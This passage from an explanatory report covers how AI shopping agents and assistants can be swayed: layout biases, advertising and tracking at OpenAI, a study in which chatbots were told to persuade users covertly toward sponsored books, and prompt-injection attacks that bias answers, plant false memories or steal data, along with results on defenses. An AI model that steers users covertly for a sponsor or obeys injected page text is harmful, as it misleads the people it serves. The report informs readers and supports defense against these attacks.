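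Timing is hard for a user to check, as with the late-night mattress recommendation. None of these experiments varied only the timing of a suggestion, so they can't show how much a provider would gain by choosing the moment well.

### When the agent chooses

In all of these experiments, a person made the final decision. If the shopper tells her assistant to pick and order a mattress, a seller only has to influence the assistant instead of her, and it may respond to things she would ignore.

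*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to test what sways these agents. Each page showed eight similar products in two rows of four, and an AI model had to buy one for a typical person. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags over hundreds of trials in each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. The table shows how often each model would choose a product that it otherwise chose 10% of the time.

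| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it appeared in the middle of the top row as when it appeared in the bottom right corner. With this model and GPT-4.1, a seller who moved a product from the bottom row to the top could have roughly doubled its price without losing sales. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce this bias, and it remained when they received a plain text list instead of a page. A shop that controls its own layout and awards its own "Overall Pick" tags could therefore influence many purchases without saying anything to the buyers.

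Sellers could also gain by rewriting their product descriptions. The researchers had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. In three quarters of the tests, this made no significant difference. In the rest, sales sometimes rose sharply, by up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover. The new descriptions contained ordinary product information and no hidden instructions, so this was not prompt injection.

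These preferences are unlikely to last. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash during the study reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, and all three models are now old. But what newer models happen to read can still sway them. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models chose between a best product and an inferior one. With no reviews, they picked the inferior product 9.09% of the time. Adding a review that criticized the best product or praised the inferior one raised this to 19.91%. A review that criticized the inferior product also made all five models more likely to choose it, though such a review would hardly make a person want the product more. Which product the review discussed mattered much more than whether the review was favorable.

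The user of such an agent sees what it bought and can check the price and rating against other shops. She doesn't see the page as the agent saw it, so she can't tell whether the agent chose the mattress on its merits or because it was in the top row. She could ask for the two runners-up before she approves the order, or repeat the request in a new session to see whether the answer changes. But getting the same answer wouldn't prove much, because an agent with a strong bias toward the top row would also be consistent.

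### Protecting the reader

Mediation can also protect people. The feed experiment on X made people feel warmer or colder toward their opponents, depending on which way the extension moved the posts, and the warmer group didn't use X significantly less. The researchers moved posts instead of deleting them. One of them, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that removing posts might raise concerns about censorship. A user who wanted a calmer feed could run such a tool without waiting for X to offer one.

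Shopping agents can also resist some sales tactics. In the mock shop, a low-stock tag had no clear effect on two of the models and made the third less likely to buy. Someone who panics when she sees a countdown might do better to let an agent shop for her. An agentic browser could also hide the countdown, untick a preselected insurance box, or add the return fee to the displayed price.

An assistant can also compare more sources than a person is likely to read. It can go through three hundred reviews of a mattress and report that the complaints about sagging all come from owners of the older model. *SUMFORU* (2025) describes a summarizer trained to write for a particular shopper's needs. It was better than the untrained version at combining conflicting reviews, a task that a shopper with little time is likely to get wrong.

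These uses require the same abilities as the harmful ones. A browser that can hide a false countdown timer can also hide a competitor's real discount, and the page would look equally tidy either way.

### Help or steering?

Every summary leaves something out, so an omission alone isn't evidence of steering. The reason for the omission matters more. The assistant is helping the shopper if it leaves out mention of summer heat because her bedroom is cold, but it is steering her if it leaves out the return fee because its provider earns a commission on completed orders, even if everything it does say is true.

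One way to tell these apart is to imagine moving the commission to a different mattress and changing nothing else. An honest summary would stay the same. The shopper can't run this test because she doesn't know who pays whom, but a provider could.

This test doesn't catch every bad summary. An agent that favors the top row for no reason is making a mistake rather than steering anyone, because no one has chosen the outcome. That changes if a shop notices and sells the top row to the highest bidder. The shopper is worse off in both cases, so an assistant should also include any fact that would probably change her decision. The summary that mentioned the free-sounding trial but not the $99 fee fails this second standard, whatever the reason for the omission.

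The second standard requires the assistant to know what she cares about, and some uses of that knowledge are better than others. *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (2026) describes a system that favors reviews about the product features a user cares about, which is useful to someone with a sore back shopping for a mattress. It also favors reviews whose tone fits the user's own tendencies. Considering tone can be reasonable, because some people give three stars to things they like. But if the system matched tone too closely, a cheerful shopper would read more praise than a gloomy shopper would about the same mattress.

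The researchers' user study measured satisfaction, confidence and purchase intention, among other things. A shop would want to know whether summaries increase purchases, but an increase wouldn't show that they helped the buyer, because a good summary of a bad mattress should make her less likely to buy it.

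## Does advertising give providers a reason to steer users?

Advertising gives a provider a financial reason to prefer one answer over another. Suppose mattress A suits the shopper best, but the maker of mattress B will pay the provider $40 if she buys B. If the assistant recommends A and the provider shows a labeled ad for B underneath, the provider earns the $40 only when she follows the ad instead of the advice. The provider would earn it more often if the assistant mentioned A's return fee and left out B's.

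An ad can also help the user, for instance if it shows her a good mattress that the assistant overlooked. The conflict becomes harmful when the payment affects what the assistant writes. There is no public evidence that this happens in any agentic browser, but ads now appear directly below the answers of the most popular chatbot.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see ads, while subscribers to the more expensive plans don't. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

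A typical ad is a labeled box below ChatGPT's answer that links to the advertiser's site. OpenAI chooses it based on the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's targeting choices. If the user has ad personalization on, the choice can also depend on her past chats, her memories and the ads she has clicked or hidden. When several ads qualify, OpenAI considers their relevance and each advertiser's bid, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*. If she turns personalization off, she still sees ads, but they depend mainly on the current conversation.

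OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, so the mattress shopper may not see an ad if she asks about her back pain. But she could easily see one if she asks which mattresses stay cool in summer.

OpenAI's central promise is that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It runs ads on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers can't change or rank what ChatGPT writes. By default, the model has no access to information about which ad appears below its answer. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

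Conversations can influence ads, because OpenAI's own ad system can use what the shopper wrote and what ChatGPT answered. Advertisers never receive the conversations and see only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

The ad system may also keep something close to a persuasion profile. OpenAI uses a person's reactions to past ads to choose new ones, and describes this as a way to make ads more relevant. Suppose a shopper sees ads for the same mattress in similar conversations, some quoting happy owners and others citing a laboratory test. If she clicks only on the ads that quote owners, her clicks contain information about what persuades her as well as what she likes. OpenAI doesn't say whether its system uses clicks to infer what persuades people.

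### Can browsing data inform the ads?

OpenAI's rules clearly allow ChatGPT's memories to inform ads, unless the user turns this off. They are less clear about browsing. The company's list of information that can inform ads doesn't include browsing history. Its guide to Atlas described browser memories as separate from ChatGPT's memory, with separate controls, and didn't mention ads.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) is broader. It includes browser data from Atlas in the personal data the company may collect, and it allows the company to use personal data to personalize ads for Free and Go users, subject to their settings. It doesn't exclude browser data from this use. The policy alone therefore wouldn't have prevented OpenAI from using Atlas browsing for ads, though this doesn't show that OpenAI ever did so.

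With OpenAI's newer tools, it is harder to separate what a user browses from what informs ads. If a user asks ChatGPT about a page and the page's content becomes part of the chat, that content is presumably part of "the current conversation", which can inform ads even when personalization is off.

### The conversion pixel

A conversion pixel is code on an advertiser's site that reports what a person did there after seeing or clicking an ad. Suppose the shopper clicks an ad in ChatGPT for an $849 mattress. The link contains an identifier, which the pixel stores in a cookie on the shop's site for 30 days. The shop can then use the pixel to report to OpenAI when she looks at a mattress, puts it in her cart, starts to check out and places an order, along with the order's price.

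If she returns without the identifier, perhaps on another device, the shop can help OpenAI recognize her by sending a hash of her email address, phone number or name. The pixel can also look for these details on the page on its own, using a feature called automatic advanced matching, according to OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel*.

OpenAI states there that it doesn't currently use pixel data to personalize ads for individual users, though it already lets advertisers opt an event out of such personalization in case this changes. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, however, lists showing "more relevant ads" as one use of data from advertisers, and gives purchases as an example of that data. Both statements can be true, because the ad system could learn from thousands of orders that mattress ads work well in conversations about moving house without recording anything about one shopper's purchases.

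Under a contract addendum that OpenAI (2026) put into effect in August, the company is usually an independent controller of the data, which means it decides how to use the data within its own terms and the law. If a person in a place with an applicable privacy law opts out and the advertiser tells OpenAI, the company may process that person's data only on the advertiser's behalf.

### The cookie that crosses sites

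In September 2026, *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) reported a more direct link between advertisers' sites and ChatGPT accounts. According to Buchodi, ChatGPT creates a random identifier, ties it to the user's account, and stores it for a year in a cookie called __obi. When the user later visits a shop that has installed OpenAI's pixel, their browser loads the pixel's code from OpenAI and sends the cookie with that request.

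A user's browser can send OpenAI an identifier even if she doesn't click an ad. On Buchodi's own phone, 12 commercial sites, including the furniture store Wayfair, caused the browser to send OpenAI the same identifier. These reports can include the page's address, though not the search terms that often follow a question mark in it. In a wider sample of traffic covering 936 advertisers' pixels, some page addresses revealed a medical condition or an interest in debt relief.

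Automatic matching was on for 638 of the 881 pixels whose setting Buchodi could determine, including those of every lender in the sample. OpenAI's documentation states that this feature hashes customer information and sends none of it raw. Buchodi found that it hashed names, email addresses and phone numbers but sent postal codes and cities unhashed.

Buchodi could see the identifier arrive with activity from many sites, but not what happened on OpenAI's servers. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) also notes that nobody observed the final match to an account. The evidence therefore shows that OpenAI can connect a shopper's visits to her ChatGPT account, but not that it does so or uses the result to choose ads.

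The cookie also has limited reach. It doesn't work on iPhones, and only about one ChatGPT session in five produced the token needed to set it. Buchodi observed the cookie in Chrome on Android and didn't test desktop Chrome.

OpenAI's cookie policy listed __obi as an analytics cookie at the time, so someone who accepted analytics cookies but refused marketing cookies would still get it. Buchodi asked OpenAI two questions about this before publishing, and its support team replied but answered neither.

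### Marketing cookies

Besides showing ads inside ChatGPT, OpenAI advertises itself on other companies' sites. It can share a cookie identifier, an IP address or a hashed email address with social networks and ad platforms so that they can show the user an ad for, say, a paid plan. OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations or uploaded files for this purpose. Its *Cookie policy* lists marketing cookies from LinkedIn, Google, Reddit, TikTok, Meta, Bing and Snapchat, among others.

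This sharing appears to be on by default for free accounts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that WIRED found the setting switched on in two free accounts but not in paid ones. Two accounts are a small sample, but the article also describes the default as applying to free users in general. Users can turn the setting off under "Marketing Privacy" in their data controls.

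Advertising companies learn from these cookies that someone uses ChatGPT. The conversion pixel sends information from shops to OpenAI, which is more useful for learning what persuades that person.

### The other providers

Anthropic made the clearest promise in February 2026, when it announced that Claude would remain free of ads, with no sponsored links next to conversations and no advertiser influence on answers. It left room to change this policy but promised to explain why if it did.

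Google earns most of its revenue from advertising and shows ads in its AI search features. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. The Decoder's article from the spring describes Google's ad tests as limited to AI search. Gemini in Chrome is related to both products, because it is an assistant like the Gemini app but runs inside the browser that many people use to search Google.

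Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot since 2023, when the product was called Bing Chat. Like Google, Microsoft owns both an assistant and an advertising business, so it could connect them without another company's cookie.

Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024, promising that its own system, not the advertiser, would write the answers. It had moved away from ads by early 2026. But its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had given advertising as a reason to build a browser. In an interview quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is a privacy minefield*, he said Perplexity wanted "data even outside the app to better understand you". He said many people used Perplexity only for work, which revealed little about what they might buy.

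His remark is the most direct public statement by a provider that browsing is valuable for advertising. It was about what people want, not which arguments persuade them. Perplexity has since pulled back from ads, so the remark doesn't describe what Comet does now.

### Shopping for a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on what an assistant could do for an advertiser. In January and February 2026, the researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive after the study. The catalog had 5,495 real Kindle titles priced between about $3 and $10.

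Some participants used an ordinary search page. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the chatbot searched the catalog, it received five books that fit the request. The software randomly marked one of the five as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest.

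The researchers compared five ways of promoting these books:

- In the search condition, sponsored books appeared at the top of each results page.
- In the chat placement condition, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- In the persuasion condition, the researchers also instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
- In the labeled condition, it had the same instruction, but participants received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.
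- In the concealed condition, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade subtly and hide that it was doing so.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat made no clear difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of participants who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%, so the persuasion changed the choice of about a third of participants. The five models did not differ significantly.

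This effect is much larger than the gains from personal data in the political experiments. The two aren't directly comparable, because changing someone's choice among books that all fit her request is easier than changing her opinion on immigration. The chatbot also described all the options, so it could make the other books less attractive.

The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and they frequently added warnings when describing unsponsored books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did more of this. They were also more likely to choose one when the chatbot connected it to their stated tastes. The researchers didn't vary these tactics at random, so the associations don't prove which ones worked. The chatbots rarely made demonstrably false claims when praising a book.

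An assistant comparing two mattresses, A and B, could use the same approach without saying anything false. It could describe A as "a firm foam mattress; some owners find it warm" and then write a full paragraph about B and sore backs.

### What participants noticed

After choosing, participants reported whether they thought the system had favored any products, and those who said yes named them. Detection accuracy is the share of named products that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

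In the persuasion condition, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but about 80% of the products those participants named were sponsored. Most people who failed to identify the sponsored products suspected no bias at all, rather than suspecting the wrong book. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the share who reported bias to 14.6%. It also made the chatbot less persuasive, since it dropped some of its most one-sided descriptions.

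The 35.1% for the labeled condition is hard to interpret. These participants had received a warning and could see the labels. The other two thirds didn't necessarily miss them, since some may have answered that the chatbot wasn't biased because they considered an openly labeled promotion fair.

### Do labels help?

People in the labeled condition chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than those in the persuasion condition, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A rough calculation from the reported errors suggests the effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The label may help a little, but it didn't cancel out the persuasion.

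The comparison is also less reliable than the one between chat placement and persuasion, because the researchers ran the labeled condition in a second study, about two weeks after the persuasion condition. The difference in results could reflect who happened to take part in each study, though the two-week gap probably had little effect.

A shopper who sees the label learns that someone paid to promote B, but not that the assistant wrote a duller description of A, and she still doesn't get the missing facts. Some of the chatbots in the labeled condition even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

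None of the five conditions resembles OpenAI's ads, which appear below an answer and are not supposed to influence it, so the experiment can't show how well labels work on those ads. Labels may work better there, because a reader can skip a separate box more easily than the sponsored part of a recommendation.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the books they had chosen. Participants could keep the book or take a $1 bonus instead. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across conditions, and the differences were not significant. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those who were only going along with the chatbot would have taken the dollar more often.

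The test is weak. The average book in the catalog cost $7.40, yet in every condition more than 60% of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. Many of them evidently didn't care much about their choice, which probably made them easier to influence. The sponsored books also fit the participants' requests as well as the others did, whereas someone steered toward a worse mattress could lose hundreds of dollars and sleep badly for years.

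The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again whether to keep their book. The share who kept it hardly changed in the search condition, but fell by 3.2 percentage points with chat placement and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions, including the labeled one. Only about a third of participants had kept their book at first, so the drop in the persuasion conditions amounts to roughly one in seven of them, though Salvi and colleagues call the drops modest.

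### Limits of the experiment

The models promoted the sponsored books because the researchers told them to. Without those instructions, they described sponsored and unsponsored books in nearly identical language. The experiment measured what current models can do for an advertiser when instructed, but it provides no evidence that commercial assistants receive such instructions.

The chatbots also knew only what a participant revealed in a single conversation lasting minutes. They had no browsing history, memory or persuasion profile. An assistant with months of data might do better, though the earlier evidence on personal data suggests the improvement would be modest. Steering on this scale apparently doesn't require a profile, so a provider could start with a few sentences of instructions.

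Finally, the participants chose a free book in one session. People spend more time choosing a mattress, and they read other sources and talk to their partners first. They may also become suspicious if an assistant keeps recommending products that disappoint them.

### From message to purchase

An assistant given a few sentences of instructions would try to persuade every user in roughly the same way. To learn what works on each person, the provider needs to know whether that person bought the product, which conversion data shows. The provider could log how the assistant described mattress B, wait for the shop's pixel to report an order, and match the order to the shopper's account. It could then train the assistant to produce more answers like those that preceded orders. The assistant might learn to treat different kinds of people differently, as the models trained on simulated users' ratings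 did.

Most of this system already exists for ads. OpenAI shows an ad, records the click and receives a report of the order. It offers advertisers "conversion optimization", and its *Conversion measurement* explains that better data about purchases gives campaigns "better context for optimization". OpenAI also lets advertisers pay per click, which the company's Asad Awan described as an incentive for it to improve its targeting, according to AdExchanger's *Will OpenAI's New Measurement Tools And Ads Manager Prove Its Worth*.

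There is no public evidence that any provider trains its assistant's answers on conversion data, such as purchases. If OpenAI did so, it would contradict its statement that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user.

Even complete conversion data would be misleading about what persuades people. Someone who has already decided on a mattress may click on its ad because it's the quickest way to the shop, and the pixel would attribute the sale to the ad. OpenAI can also count orders placed within a day of someone seeing an ad without clicking it. It reports these orders, the least reliable part of the data, separately and doesn't use them for bidding or optimization. As with product summaries, a provider could measure the real effect only by randomly varying the ad or the answer.

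Ads could also affect answers even if the model isn't trained on purchases. Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant and keeps the one that brings in more revenue. That version might earn more because it often ends answers by suggesting products to compare, which leads to more conversations where ads can appear. Advertising would then have shaped the assistant's answers, even though no advertiser changed an answer and the model may never have seen an ad. OpenAI says it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue, which would rule out such a choice if the company applies the principle to every test.

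### What holds providers back

Subscriptions reduce the conflict, because a provider that earns $20 a month from a user has less need to earn $40 from a mattress maker. But they do little for the more than 90% of ChatGPT users who, according to The Decoder, don't pay. OpenAI also reportedly has an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*.

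Reputation matters too, since an assistant that people don't trust is worth little to them or to advertisers. Whether this is enough depends on how many users would notice. Let *f* be the payment for a sale, $\Delta$ the increase in the share of users who buy, *q* the share who notice the steering, and *L* what the provider loses when one of them does. Steering pays if

$$\Delta f > qL$$

In the book experiments, open persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over chat placement, and 22.3% reported bias. If a provider earned $40 per sponsored sale, persuasion would be profitable as long as each person who noticed cost it less than about $62, or roughly three months of a $20 monthly subscription. For concealed persuasion, the limit is only about $38, because hiding the intent reduced sales more than it reduced suspicion. When a free user leaves,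 the provider loses only her ad revenue, so the risk of losing users restrains it least with the people who see ads.

These numbers are only an illustration, since people buying a mattress may behave differently from people choosing a free book. They also leave out the provider's greatest risk, which is that one employee with access to the instructions could expose the practice to every user at once and reveal that the provider had broken a public promise. That risk is a much stronger deterrent than individual shoppers' suspicions, but only if someone who knows is willing to talk.

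Ordinary labeled ads don't seem to carry the same risk. In March 2026, OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that its ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. If so, a provider can earn money from ads without losing users' trust, which makes secret steering less tempting but also means users won't punish a gradual increase in advertising.

Competition lets people who dislike ads switch to another provider, and Anthropic's promise makes it riskier for rivals to compromise their answers. But a user can only leave over steering she knows about, and an assistant with months of memories about her is harder to replace than a search engine.

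The restraint OpenAI emphasizes most is keeping its ad systems separate from the chat model. If the chat model has no information about which advertiser has paid, it can't favor that advertiser in a particular answer. This protects against pressure from advertisers, but it doesn't restrict OpenAI itself, which controls both systems and decides what to reward the chat model for. Users also can't check that the separation exists.

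### When the agent skips the ads

An agentic browser can also threaten other companies' advertising. A shop like Amazon earns money from sponsored products that people see while they look for something else. If the mattress shopper sends an agent, she may see none of them. In the mock shop described earlier, a "Sponsored" tag made all three AI models slightly less likely to choose a product. News and review sites have a similar problem when people read a summary instead of opening the page.

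Amazon sued Perplexity in a California federal court in November 2025 because Perplexity's browser, Comet, could log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things there. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser and of continuing after Amazon told it to stop. It argued that this put customers' accounts at risk and made their shopping worse. Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permission as the customer who sends it, and accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing people ads and confusing offers.

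In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's Comet browser from the password-protected parts of Amazon. She found that Amazon was likely to succeed in arguing that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Later that month, an appeals court put the order on hold.

The case is about access to computers, not advertising, and Amazon's security concerns may well be sincere. But Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep Comet out, because it sells ads and has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. If shops can exclude outside agents, shoppers may have to rely on an assistant that works for the shop. If shops have to admit them, advertisers who lose their audience on Amazon's pages will have more reason to pay the companies whose agents choose what to buy.

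## Can a web page make the assistant mislead its user?

A mattress maker can influence a shopper's assistant without paying the assistant's provider, by writing text for the assistant to read and putting it on its own website, in a customer review or in an email. Prompt injection occurs when the assistant wrongly treats that text as an instruction. A company the shopper has never heard of could steer her this way, even if her provider is honest and shows no ads.

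### Why an assistant can mistake a page for a request

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. When the shopper asks for a summary of a review, that sequence contains the provider's rules, her question and the review. Developers can put markers around the review and train the model to treat everything between them as information, not instructions, but this learned behavior can fail. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the problem to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data.

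Well-written database software has such a boundary, so it stores whatever a customer types in the name field as a name. An assistant can't get the same protection by ignoring every sentence that looks like a command, because many commands on web pages are legitimate. The shopper may need to enter a code at checkout, or let the foam expand for a day before she sleeps on it.

Prompt injection changes what an agent is trying to do, whereas persuasive page design, such as an "Overall Pick" tag, sways an agent that is still trying to do what the user asked. The distinction is not always clear. In a survey of public web pages, Google found that some site owners had written instructions asking AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. Google considers these instructions benign but notes that the same method could be used to add false information.

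### Biased answers, false memories and stolen profiles

An injection can mislead the shopper in the answer she is reading, or plant false information in the assistant's memory that biases later answers. It can also steal her user model, which an outsider could use to work out how to persuade her.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, helps explain how these outcomes are connected. It divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat, the outside servers that run the model, the websites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. An attack moves data between zones that the browser should keep apart. Its examples cover the first and third outcomes, and the same reasoning applies to memory.

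| Outcome | What has to happen | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Biased answer | Outside text enters the chat | Influence over one decision |
| False memory | Outside text enters the chat, and the assistant saves some of it | Influence over later decisions |
| Stolen user model | Outside text and private data both enter the chat, and the assistant sends something out | Knowledge of how to persuade this person |

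Biasing an answer requires the least from an attacker, who only has to get text into the chat. Trail of Bits used a document to make one assistant recommend an invented company that supposedly made AI training a hundred times cheaper. In a similar test, the assistant claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The researchers also wrote the document so that anyone who asked for a summary would get a harmless description of something else.

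The Trail of Bits attack that comes closest to planting a false memory added pages to the user's browsing history. In a browser that derives memories from history, a few planted visits could create a false memory that the shopper is interested in a brand she has never looked at. The company also got an assistant to silently log the user in to an attacker's account, where she might enter private information without realizing the account wasn't hers.

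Trail of Bits stole data by combining an injection with the assistant's access to sites where the user was logged in. It extracted contact names and snippets of messages from an Instagram account after sending the account a malicious message. It also worked out a user's city from personalized search results. A similar attack could steal a user model, which can also be small. A note that a woman has a sore back, has $900 to spend and trusts mattress owners more than laboratories would be shorter than most emails. A mattress seller could use it to choose a pitch, and a scammer could use it to write to her posing as someone who also has back pain.

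Trail of Bits named no products because the companies whose browsers it attacked declined to coordinate on disclosure, so outsiders can't check whether the companies have since fixed the problems. Other researchers have found similar problems. Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026 and found that in four of them, an injection on one page could get around this policy through the assistant. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams successfully attacked AI agents within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude's Chrome extension and an agent's memory.

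### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses have already tried to plant false memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to make an assistant remember a company favorably. The prompts came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, such as health, finance and legal services.

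The usual method was a button labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favor it in future conversations. In the most aggressive examples, companies tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy in the assistant's memory. Microsoft found free tools that generate such buttons, marketed as a way to make a site more visible in AI answers.

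This trick gets around one of the main defenses, which is training the model to distrust text from web pages. The text arrives in the box where the user normally types, so it looks like her own request. If the assistant saves it to memory, it also looks like one of her preferences. When the shopper later asks about mattresses, an assistant honestly trying to suit her tastes would favor the company that planted the memory.

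Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. It found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some attacks reported earlier no longer worked on its own Copilot. Its sample came only from email, so the true number of companies is probably higher. Microsoft recommends that users look for planted memories and delete them, which many assistants allow. This is harder in ChatGPT because its summary of what it remembers may leave out details.

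### Injections on real websites

Khodayari and colleagues searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Including two other sources, they found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors.

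Most had nothing to do with persuasion. The largest group tried to make AI systems produce garbage, thousands of others tried to protect a site's content or detect bots, and only 13 tried to steal data. But 1,521, about a tenth, tried to improve someone's reputation. Of these, 1,040 promoted content or products, 542 demanded citations and 502 demanded positive reviews, with some doing more than one.

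The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize pages containing 100 of them, in four formats. Closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials (0.6%), and small open models followed it in 4.2%. However, the researchers counted a success when a model followed the injection instead of summarizing the page, so the test provides little evidence about complete summaries that are slightly too favorable to a product. They also searched for injections using known phrases, which would have missed one written as a friendly suggestion.

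Google's April 2026 survey used the same archive and found a similar mix of pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, and businesses promoting themselves. One promotional injection seemed to come from automated marketing software. Google reported that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it uses "malicious" to mean theft and destruction, so the increase may not apply to promotion.

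For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Perplexity and two universities, built 38,675 test pages, each with one injection. They took 32,187 of the injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Of all the injections, 16,707 were meant to trigger an unauthorized action, 6,887 to steal data, and only 1,209 to spread misinformation.

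Data theft is therefore far more common in this collection than in the public archive. One likely reason is that thousands of the injections were in emails and shared documents, which often hold private information and aren't in a public archive. The collection can't show how often a typical user encounters an injection, because the researchers started mainly with pages that a detector had flagged.

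### Extensions that spy on their users

In the attacks described so far, the assistant worked for the user until someone tricked it. Some people install an assistant that was malicious from the start or became malicious later.

Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, examined 5,551 extensions that appeared in Chrome's store between January and mid-September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They found 154 malicious ones, or 2.8%, that no one had reported before. Some had little to do with AI, such as one that offered Pokémon cursors. The paper also lists about 30 malicious extensions that were clearly built around generative AI, most of which other researchers had already reported.

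One of the new finds, Perplexity Search, sent whatever a user typed in the address bar to a stranger's server, which then forwarded her to the real Perplexity. She got the answer she expected, so she had no reason to suspect anything. A question in her own words may reveal far more about her than a few search terms would.

An imitation of the DeepSeek chatbot, which other researchers had already reported, was harmless when it entered the store, but an update made it malicious. The list also includes one version of TinaMind, one of the assistants in the UC Davis traffic audit. The paper doesn't say whether TinaMind's developers were responsible, and the investigation it cites for that entry was about attackers hijacking a legitimate extension.

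Supersonic AI, which had 26 users, offered to summarize emails and write replies. It sent its own server the text of every email the user opened, including a code for verifying a LinkedIn account. Seetharam and colleagues treat this as theft, but that is debatable. Any assistant that summarizes email on a remote server has to send the email there, and Harpa also sent full pages in the UC Davis audit. Network traffic alone can't show what the recipient does with the data.

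The paper describes extensions that stole data or earned commissions by tricking people into installing other software. It doesn't report any that built persuasion profiles. Still, a hostile extension with permission to read and change every page could build one without getting past any of the provider's defenses against prompt injection.

### How well the defenses work

Model training has improved quickly. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser, and none of the valid ones succeeded. With Sonnet 4.6, changing the developer's instructions made no difference, even when they encouraged the model to follow directions on the page, so the resistance seems to come from training. The tests included only a few dozen runs per model, and people had written the attacks in advance.

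Anthropic also adds safeguards around the model. Its strongest setting, auto mode, combines injection detectors with a classifier that checks each action before it runs. In a September 2026 test, Anthropic tried attacks by professional testers in 110 browser scenarios, making ten attempts at each. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
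|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

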